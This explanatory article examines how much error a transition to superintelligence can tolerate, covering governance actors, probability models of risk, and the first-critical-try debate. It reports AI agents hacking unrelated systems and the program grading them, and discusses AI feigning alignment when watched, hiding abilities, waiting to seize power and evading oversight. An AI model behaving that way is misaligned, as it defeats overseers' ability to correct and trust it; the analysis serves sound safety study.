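# Coordination, governance and planning for a safe transition to superintelligence, and how much error it can tolerate

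## What a safe transition to superintelligence means

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work, including building better AI. Nobody has built it yet. The transition to superintelligence begins when AI speeds up AI research and ends when the world is stable, either with superintelligence or with a lasting decision to do without it. Researchers, company leaders and officials disagree about how well people must act during this period for it to end well. Some think it requires nearly flawless coordination between companies and states, because a handful of mistakes could be impossible to undo. Others expect ordinary laws, audits and repairs to be enough, even with many mistakes along the way.

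### The basic terms

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) uses "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI more exactly, as a single system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the top human level. A superintelligence could run hundreds of times faster than people and take the place of whole companies or nations.

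In the United States, "superintelligence" now has a second, official meaning. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The order uses an existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, including a film recommender. The technology industry usually still uses the word in its older, much narrower sense.

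Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check it. This is difficult because of how developers make these systems. A modern AI model is a neural network, a structure of billions or trillions of numbers that a training process gradually adjusts until the network scores well on chosen tasks. Developers don't write instructions for its behaviour the way they do for a conventional program. Aguirre compares reading the numbers to looking for thoughts inside a brain. Developers can test a model in the situations they think of, but they have to infer what it will do in others.

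Compute means the specialised chips needed to train and run AI, and the processing done on them. It matters to governments because chips are physical objects and only a few companies make them.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) describes a small example of such work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of the company's training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two to three days. This was repair work on a problem chosen by a human. By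 August 2026, however, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by the company's own count, as Huamani reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. The far end of this trend is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successor with no human involved.

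A feedback loop of this kind need not explode. The Xerox 914, an office copier from 1959, presumably helped Xerox's staff design the next copier, but the effect died out almost at once. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use this example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) to show what an explosion would require. They argue that each doubling of research effort has to yield at least a doubling of software performance, and has to keep doing so through many doublings. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a factor of 1.5, progress starts to slow immediately. The paper uses past efficiency gains in several kinds of software to estimate a roughly even chance of a self-accelerating loop.

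### Which outcomes count as safe

A transition is safe if it avoids three permanent outcomes: human extinction, the loss of human control, and the seizure of power by a small group. Humans lose control if AI systems make the decisions that matter and people can no longer correct or stop them. An AI might seize that control, or people might hand it over so gradually that no one notices a takeover. A small group, such as a government faction or the leadership of one company, could also use superintelligence to seize power permanently. Alignment alone cannot prevent this, since a perfectly obedient system could help its owners carry out a coup.

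A large cyberattack, a financial crash or a decade of mass unemployment would be terrible, but a transition that included one could still be safe if people kept the ability to recover, because the harm would not be permanent.

Writers draw the line in different places. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concentrates on extinction, to which the institute's research leaders give a probability above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, adds irreversible concentration of power to extinction as the likely results of the present race. MacAskill and Moorhouse go wider. They reject the "all or nothing" view on which everything depends on alignment, and include new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space among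 the decisions that people could get wrong and find hard to reverse. For Aguirre even a kindly superintelligence would be a defeat, because the future would belong to it and no longer to humans. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, counts a loss on the other side as well: never building the technology would deprive people of cures and prosperity. (Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in building it. He also mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.)

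The choice of definition affects how much error a transition can tolerate. The margin for error is how far actions can fall short before the outcome becomes an irrecoverable catastrophe. All of these definitions count extinction as a failure, and stricter ones rule out more outcomes, so a stricter definition can shrink the margin but never widen it. For example, a badly drafted treaty might keep everyone alive but leave one government permanently in charge of the world. That mistake is fatal only if the definition counts permanent seizures of power as well as extinction. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about the margin because they define a safe transition differently.

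### Who decides what

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States. They decide when to train a new model, whether to use it internally before release, how many people and chips to devote to safety, and how much to show outsiders. They make these choices under pressure from close rivals. In a passage that StanislavKrym reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

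The US government can pass binding laws, restrict exports of advanced chips and negotiate with other states, but its main step in autumn 2026 was a voluntary accord. Six companies (the five above and the chipmaker Nvidia) signed the one-page document at the White House in September, and Trump called it "morally binding", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Under the accord, the companies police themselves, with checks that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

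China is one of the two leading AI powers, and its government decides whether Chinese developers accept any shared limit and whether foreigners may check that they keep to it. Other states have less influence over the leading models. However, a few, notably Taiwan and the Netherlands, host companies that the chip supply depends on, and any state can set rules for AI sold in its own market.

Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit research group, test models and report what they find. Anthropic promised in September to give evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and Amodei compares the arrangement to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The comparison somewhat overstates the evaluators' power, because the law backs a bank supervisor's objections, while evaluators who work by invitation can mostly only publish theirs.

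### AI in December 2026

Current AI systems work as agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. Favaro and Clark cite METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from earlier in 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. By August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the newest leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, also reports that in early December US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in code-breaking. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that people were still better at judging which problems matter and which results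 to trust. The agents' reliability is also uneven. In one incident in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but fears that a more capable swarm with the same defects could have caused a catastrophe.

### The case for a small margin

The argument that the transition leaves little room for error has five premises.

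1. Some failures are irrecoverable. Engineers normally learn from accidents, and a society that has permanently lost control of its AI gets no second attempt. OpenAI's leaders drew the consequence in 2023, when they wrote that in the face of existential risk "we can't just be reactive".

2. Time is short. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the shortage is worse than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

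3. One defector is enough. If nine developers hold back and a tenth builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, the consequences reach everyone. OpenAI's leaders observed in 2023 that the cost of building such a system falls each year while the number of builders grows.

4. Violations are hard to detect. A better training method is an idea, and it leaves fewer traces than a missile silo. The same OpenAI statement held that stopping superintelligence would need something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

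5. Alignment must be very reliable. Developers run a model as many thousands of copies, so a rare fault gets many chances to appear. A fault that shows up once in a million tasks will show up about a hundred times in a hundred million. If a single appearance could be catastrophic, a standard that would be excellent in most industries is too low.

The premises depend on one another. With decades to spare, developers could improve alignment by trial and error, and if violations were easy to see, other states could stop a defector early. Without the first premise, the other four describe a harmful period from which people would recover. One participant's estimate in the online discussion of *The Problem* suggests how much a single premise can matter. The participant said that three years of work with AI near the human level, before it became plainly superintelligent, would make an AI takeover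 look about three times less likely.

### The case that fallible institutions suffice

The opposing view is that a collection of imperfect safeguards can keep the risk low, because each one catches some of what the others miss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. With the right choices, he believes, people can make the risks very small, though never zero. The White House accord has a similar layered design, with controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Layers appeal partly because three safeguards that each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in a thousand, provided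 that they fail independently.

The essay *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* grants that nobody learns from an existential catastrophe, but points out that this is true of every existential risk, including very improbable ones. It argues that irrecoverable failure calls for great precision only if it is also reasonably likely. Someone who never wants bottled water to upset their stomach has to succeed with the first bottle, but that is no reason for alarm because the water is unlikely to make them ill.

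The feedback loop may level off, which would give researchers more time, and they can study models that are capable but not yet overwhelming. Amodei thinks that even one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The rest of the world would also have some defence against a defector, since well-built AI is likely to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. The small number of chipmakers makes defection easier to detect. Aguirre, who wants to stop short of superintelligence altogether, considers verification and enforcement feasible through the chip supply chain. Alignment can be less than perfect if monitoring catches a model's bad actions before they do lasting harm.

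Few writers fully hold either position. Amodei accepts that time is short and wants to slow development, but says a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He interprets Amodei as believing that restraint within the United States could be enough to make the risk very small, though he concedes that Amodei never says so outright. Amodei's own September plan includes coordination with China as its third step.

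## What a margin for error is

A margin for error is the gap between planned performance and the worst performance that would still avoid an irrecoverable catastrophe. If a government plans to find any secret AI project within two months, and such a project would become unstoppable after six, the margin is four months. If the project would become unstoppable after three weeks, the plan has no margin and fails even if every official does what they promised.

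### Four kinds of margin

That example measures the margin as a length of time. People who discuss the transition to superintelligence use at least four measures, often without saying which one they mean.

- Failure rate: how often a safeguard may fail. If developers expect a monitoring program to miss one dangerous action in a thousand, and could still recover if it missed one in a hundred, the program can perform ten times worse than planned.
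- Delay: how late a correction may come, as in the case of the secret project.
- Defectors: how many actors may break the rules. An agreement among ten developers that still works after two of them leave has a margin of two.
- Attempts: how many times people may fail before they have to succeed. A rocket company can lose several rockets on the way to orbit, while a climber without a rope cannot fall once.

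These margins affect one another. Suppose a company's AI agents attempt 200 dangerous actions a year and its monitor misses one in a hundred, so two get through. If the damage takes a month to become permanent and engineers can undo it in a week, the company is fairly safe. But if the damage becomes permanent within a day, the same monitor is inadequate.

A plan can also tolerate a lot of one kind of error and very little of another. A treaty might survive three small countries refusing to sign, yet collapse if inspectors arrive a month late. The claim that one defector is enough to cause a catastrophe implies that the margin for defectors is zero, but it leaves open how much time the other parties would have to respond.

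### Small margins and high risks

The probability of disaster is the probability that the error exceeds the margin, so it depends on the usual size of the errors as well as the size of the margin. For example, a careful walker on a narrow bridge can be safer than someone who staggers across a wide one.

For example, suppose a walker's drift from the centre line follows a bell curve. On a bridge with 20 centimetres on each side, a walker whose typical drift (the standard deviation) is 5 centimetres falls about once in 16,000 crossings. On a bridge twice as wide, a walker whose typical drift is 20 centimetres falls about once in 22 crossings.

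Someone can therefore expect the transition to go well despite a tiny margin, because the developers are few and careful, or expect a disaster despite a wide margin, because the developers are racing. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* uses a bottled-water example to make a similar point about attempts, that an irreversible failure may still be very unlikely.

A longer lead over rivals increases the margin for error, while better training and outside audits make errors less likely. Nobody has yet seen how reliably companies and governments act when superintelligence is within reach, which is a reason to put more effort into increasing the margin than they would need if they had experience with the situation.

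### Requirements that must all hold

Suppose that a safe transition has five independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met. The chance of meeting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten requirements, it is about 35%. In general, if n independent requirements each have probability p of being met, the probability of meeting them all is pⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting all five, each would need about a 99% chance, since 0.95^(1/5) is 0.9898.

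When one requirement is much less likely to hold than the others, almost all the benefit comes from improving that one. If four requirements each hold with 99% probability and a fifth with 60%, the chance that all five hold is 58%, and making the first four certain raises it only to 60%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a competent government might meet all five requirements and an incompetent one might meet none. Without that assumption, five estimates of 90% are compatible with an overall chance of success anywhere from 50% to 90%. The overall chance is 90% if the five requirements are always met or missed together. It is 50% if no two are ever missed together, because each then adds its full 10% to the chance of failure.

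### Safeguards that back each other up

Success is much more likely when any one safeguard is enough. If four independent safeguards each fail half the time, all four fail together in only 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of cases. That is a lower failure rate than in the example above with five requirements, even though each requirement was more reliable than each of these safeguards.

Even a small chance of a shared failure changes this result considerably. Suppose that in 5% of cases a shared cause defeats all four safeguards at once, and that in the rest each safeguard fails independently half the time. The chance of total failure rises to about 11%. With ten safeguards it is still 5.1%, and adding more can't bring it below 5%. A shared cause might be a single AI model that writes a company's code, monitors its agents and audits the results, so that one blind spot affects all three jobs. *AI Alignment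 Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the question of whether alignment methods also share causes of failure.

Dependence, the tendency to succeed or fail together, therefore helps when every requirement has to hold and hurts when one working safeguard is enough.

Safety engineers picture layered safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) applies this model to general-purpose AI, arguing that developers should not rely on any single line of defence. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises the model for treating failures as random. It argues that the risk in real disasters depends on how a system is put together, and that the best designs remove a hazard rather than guard against it.

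The assumption that failures are random may hold even less well for advanced AI. Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system that seeks power would work against the people containing it. Such a system could look for the one path that gets past every safeguard. Multiplying the safeguards' average failure rates would then understate the danger.

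### Risks that return every year

A small risk becomes large if people face it often enough. With a constant 1% risk of catastrophe each year, the chance of surviving 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, and the chance of surviving a century is 37%. A 95% chance of surviving 50 years requires keeping the yearly risk to about 0.1%.

The important assumption is that the risk stays constant. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of survival never falls below about 86%, however long people wait. A short period of danger is also much easier to survive than a permanent one. If the transition lasts ten years and the danger ends with it, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to a little under 10%.

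### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) applies the Swiss cheese model to the whole future of AI. It begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen.

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and nobody manages to build AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.
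- Ban, which they call a cultural plateau: humanity forbids the research that would lead to such AI.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but destroying humanity would not serve their goals.
- Oversight: some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

A scientific barrier to building AI smarter than humans, a worldwide ban, or successful alignment could each be enough to keep people safe, but the paper describes a serious obstacle to each. Researchers have a great deal of money and talent for overcoming scientific barriers, and millions of human-level AI systems could be dangerous even if nobody built anything smarter. A ban has to hold everywhere, although each country and company would gain by breaking it. Alignment has to survive competition between people and AI for resources and control, though it only requires AI systems to have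 no interest in harming people.

Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation-states often clash as they pursue their own interests, but this alone gives little reason to think they will destroy humanity. A parent needs some money and influence to care for a child, but doesn't therefore seek as much of both as possible. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point in their response to critics, but note that states keep the peace partly through deterrence, which works only between opponents of roughly comparable strength. People may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful system. The exchange leaves alignment possible, and Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne never claimed that its chances were extremely low.

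The paper estimates the probability of doom by multiplying the chances that each of the four ways fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. The table shows its five main examples.

| View | Technical plateau works | Ban works | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
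| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each slice nine times the pessimist's chance of working, so the optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times lower. The paper mistakenly describes this as a 6,561-fold difference in the chance of survival, but the two survival chances are 99.99% and 34%. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and think a risk of at least 5% is hard to avoid. They point out that even someone who puts the combined chance of a plateau or a ban at 80% must believe that alignment or oversight would work at least 75% of the time in the remaining cases to keep the total risk from exceeding 5%.

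The definition of survival is fairly lenient. Destruction covers extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world ruled by AI systems that leave people free in their private lives counts as survival. For anyone who regards permanent loss of control as a catastrophe, the table understates the risk.

The slices also interfere with one another. In one of the paper's scenarios, an AI system becomes capable of destroying a small city, and a safety technology stops it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development. Ten years later a stronger system gets past the old technology and destroys humanity. A person who estimates each slice separately would miss that good oversight can prevent an accident that might have led to a ban. This doesn't mean that people should let accidents happen, and according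 to the paper, preventing any particular accident may barely affect the chance of a ban.

### Does powerful AI need perfect oversight?

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that oversight of arbitrarily powerful AI requires arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms, and that people are unlikely to achieve such reliability.

Their argument starts from the fact that safety methods depend on bottlenecks that can fail. A human supervisor can overlook a warning, and a shutdown switch can break. They consider survival over a few thousand years, during which small risks accumulate. With a yearly risk of one in a thousand, the chance of lasting 3,000 years is only 5%, compared with 74% at one in ten thousand. AI systems also keep improving, so a method that controls one generation may not work on the next.

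Better AI can also produce better safety methods, but the authors argue that new abilities will still sometimes arrive before anyone has learned to control them. They argue that enough of these dangerous periods could destroy humanity, even if safety is ahead most of the time. They add that researchers with a perfectly safe system would probably use the opportunity to build a more powerful one.

This is a good argument against relying on oversight forever while AI grows without limit, but a much weaker one against relying on it during a transition that ends. Over ten years, a risk of one in a thousand per year comes to about 1%. Even over a very long period, the total depends on whether the danger shrinks. If each dangerous period is half as risky as the one before, the combined risk of any number of periods is at most twice that of the first. The paper gives reasons to doubt that the danger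 will shrink this steadily, but they don't show that it can't. The argument does establish that a plan based on oversight needs some account of how the danger eventually falls or the growth of AI eventually stops.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

The older way to estimate the risk is to list the steps that must occur for AI to cause a catastrophe. In a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith considered six such steps that might all occur by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had occurred.

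1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand their strategic position and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
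5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5%. Carlsmith described this number as highly unstable. His low and high estimates for the steps gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, and by late 2026 the first two steps look close to settled. Setting both to 100% and leaving the other four unchanged gives 10%.

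Carlsmith describes steps to disaster, and Cappelen and colleagues describe ways to survive. In both accounts, a catastrophe happens only if several things all go wrong, so blocking any one of them prevents it. This gives people several chances to correct a mistake. Carlsmith thinks, for example, that failures costing trillions might still lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements before humanity permanently loses power.

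### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to produce misleadingly small numbers, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, and arrived at about a 2% chance of clearing them all. After Trump had cleared four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance that he would clear the last two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

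Yudkowsky identifies three causes. People fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. For example, a candidate who has won four contests is probably stronger than anyone thought. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome. Finally, they prefer to give each stage a moderate probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into more stages. Ten stages at 80% each give an overall probability of about 11%, and twenty give about 1%.

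Others defend the method. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had deliberately left out alternative routes because he thought one route far more likely than any other. In the online discussion, one participant recalled that top forecasters in a prediction project used the method all the time. Another complained that calling it a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

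Carlsmith anticipated the objection. He warns about the same biases in his report, and he treats 5% as a lower bound because AI could cause a catastrophe without all six steps. But he also warns that condensing an argument into very few steps can hide how many things it requires. As a check, he reduced the six steps to three, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six-step version.

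Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares suspects that even this is too low, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But he and Carlsmith multiplied the same three steps, so the number of stages cannot explain why Carlsmith got 5% and Soares got 77%. They disagree about AI itself, especially about how hard alignment is and how easily a misaligned system could overpower everyone else.

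The objection applies to pessimists too. Someone who lists twenty things that must go right can make survival look almost impossible, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes a related mistake. Adding up many separate routes to an outcome, and slightly overestimating the probability of each, can make almost anything look likely. The case for a small margin, with its requirements for coordination, verification and alignment, needs the same scrutiny as Carlsmith's six steps.

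The philosopher Leonard Dung proposes using both methods. A list of ways to survive will omit some, so it gives an upper bound on the risk. A list of steps to disaster omits other routes to disaster, so it gives a lower bound. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of their estimates is wrong. Dung's main example of an omitted way to survive is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where the others would stop any one of them from taking over.

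Cappelen and colleagues agree to add this as a fifth possibility, and they accept that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. They doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare their position to that of a host who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and so has covered most of the reasons a friend might not come. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because people have much experience of parties and none of a transition to superintelligence. A fifth possibility that worked half the time would halve the moderate optimist's risk, to about 3%.

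### Necessary requirements and substitutes

Much of the dispute about the margin is over which requirements must all be met and which can replace one another. Suppose four things each have an independent 50% chance of success: an agreement between states to stop development, a way to verify it, a reliable alignment method, and enough time for developers to apply that method.

| What safety requires | Chance of a safe outcome |
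|---|---|
| All four | 6% |
| Either a verified agreement, or alignment with enough time to apply it | 44% |
| Any one of the four | 94% |

The four estimates are the same in every row, so two people could agree on all of them and still reach opposite conclusions about how much error the transition can tolerate.

The middle row is closest to how the pieces fit together, though real cases are messier. An agreement that nobody can check gives each side a reason to suspect the other, so agreement and verification largely depend on each other. A permanent ban can replace alignment, because if nobody builds a superintelligence, there is none to align. A temporary pause gives researchers more time, but they still have to solve alignment before it ends. Monitoring can partly make up for imperfect alignment, but only while the system can't evade it.

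The margin for error also depends on how safety is defined. If a permanent seizure of power counts as a catastrophe, a safe transition also requires preventing one, and better alignment cannot make up for failing to do so.

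## Whether the first serious failure can be survived

People have made most dangerous technologies safe by trial and error. When a boiler burst, engineers worked out why and gave the next one a better valve. The case for a small margin of error starts from the premise that this method will fail with superintelligence, because the worst accident would leave nobody able to build the next version. If that is right, there is no margin for a failed attempt.

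### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the argument, that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. An AI would have reached that level if, for example, it could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacked. Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but argues that once they run a dangerous one, they can no longer correct a sufficiently bad mistake.

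He thinks alignment is possible, and that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. In his view, it is difficult mainly because people won't get those retries. He would accept a powerful and useful AI that had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he is almost certain that present methods would kill everyone.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a more general argument in *The Precipice* (2020), which covers engineered pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Societies usually learn to manage a risk by suffering harm from it and then creating laws and institutions that would have prevented that harm. An existential catastrophe can happen only once, so people have to prepare for it in advance, and without past cases they can't easily estimate its likelihood. Ord's argument doesn't settle whether smaller accidents can teach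 people enough to avoid an existential catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people could survive the first serious failure. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) compares alignment to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Their central claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth will die" (quoted by Ethics Unwrapped). The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* defines the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they also argue that people might first get no warning shot, meaning a visible and survivable failure that shows a danger before it becomes irrecoverable.

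### From weak systems to strong ones

Developers can run thousands of harmless trials on weak systems, which would be enough if strong systems behaved the same way. Suppose an AI never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs. If its true failure rate were above 0.3%, testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so they can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But they learn little from this about a later run in which the AI has an option it never had in testing.

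Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect such a change. Developers can't train an AI by letting it kill people and then correcting it, so they have to train it where its mistakes are harmless. An AI first gets a real opportunity to overpower its creators when it is already strong enough to do so. Researchers can stage such an opportunity for a weaker model, but he expects training against it to produce only shallow fixes. An AI might also act aligned because it knows people are watching. And if its abilities improve suddenly, many of these problems could appear at once.

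His main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many surviving descendants, and for most of history human desires served that end well enough. Then technology advanced very quickly, and people invented contraception, which let them satisfy the same desires without having children.

Researchers could try to produce and study the dangerous behaviours early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky thinks this helps only if they predict every important problem, reproduce it accurately and find solutions that still work on the stronger system.

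### What weaker systems can teach

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that experiments and failures before then can teach people nothing about alignment. He thinks Yudkowsky often confuses the two claims. *AGI Ruin* does allow for some learning, so the two men disagree mostly about how much of it carries over to the critical try.

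Christiano expects much of what researchers learn from weaker AI to carry over to stronger AI, because developers can keep training AI as its intelligence gradually rises and don't need to jump from a harmless system to an overwhelming one. Before any AI can build the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's examples, other AIs will have done slightly less impressive things. An AI would struggle to hide its abilities, since training favours models that show them. Researchers can study deception in weak models, and if they solve it, they can move on to the problems it would have hidden. Christiano also argues that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, it should be able to speed up alignment research a great deal.

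Clara Collier, a critic of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suspects that the dispute over it comes down to whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, she says the book fails to answer a strong argument that gradual progress might keep people safe. She doesn't claim that it definitely will.

Gradual progress makes the last harmless system similar in ability to the first dangerous one, but the two could still behave differently. Suppose an AI would try to seize power only if it had at least a 50% chance of success. Successive versions with a 1%, 10% and 40% chance would all behave well, but a later version with a 55% chance would not. This requires every version to be patient and to judge its chances well. If ten versions each had an independent 20% chance of making a clumsy early attempt that people noticed,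 the chance of at least one such attempt would be 89%. However, developers build each version much like the one before, so if one version learned to wait, the others probably would too.

Christiano argues that companies can sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it. He thinks that experts may not agree about the danger until it is serious, and that governments could respond badly even if experts did agree. He concludes that this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but affects the science much less.

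Failures also vary in severity. An AI might cheat on a test, break into a company's computers or shut down a power grid, and people could recover from each of these. Christiano considers it very unlikely that a single failure would rapidly lead to doom. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open. But an early failure does little good unless people notice it, then find and fix its cause before something worse happens. If they fix only the symptom, they may become more confident even though the risk hasn't fallen.

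### The Doomed Rock Climber

If small failures are useful, we lose something by preventing them. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that preventing a small failure can do harm even if nobody would have learned anything from it. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. They say it would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from four feet would break a few bones and a fall from higher up could kill her.

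Applied to AI, the argument has four premises.

1. Certain failure: a safety failure will occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. Getting worse: the more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Comparison: safety measures increase the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. Common decency: people shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

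The conclusion is that people should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present the argument as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false. They don't object to sterilising surgical instruments or using checklists in aircraft maintenance, because these precautions don't obviously lead to more dangerous instruments or aircraft.

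Optimists reject the certain failure premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough to answer the argument, because a rarer disaster tends to come later, when AI is more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can stay ahead. Two of their reasons, which also appear in *AI Survival Stories*, are that every safety measure has fallible parts (bottlenecking) and that danger will sometimes get ahead even if safety usually keeps pace (equilibrium fluctuation). They add that the later this happens, the worse the disaster will be. Their third reason, the perfection barrier, is that safety requires fine control but damage doesn't. For example, if a bullseye covers a tenth of a target, hitting it can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target at all.

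The perfection barrier is more convincing for some measures than for others. Giving an AI exactly the right goals may require great precision, but cutting the power to a data centre does not, though people would have to do it in time.

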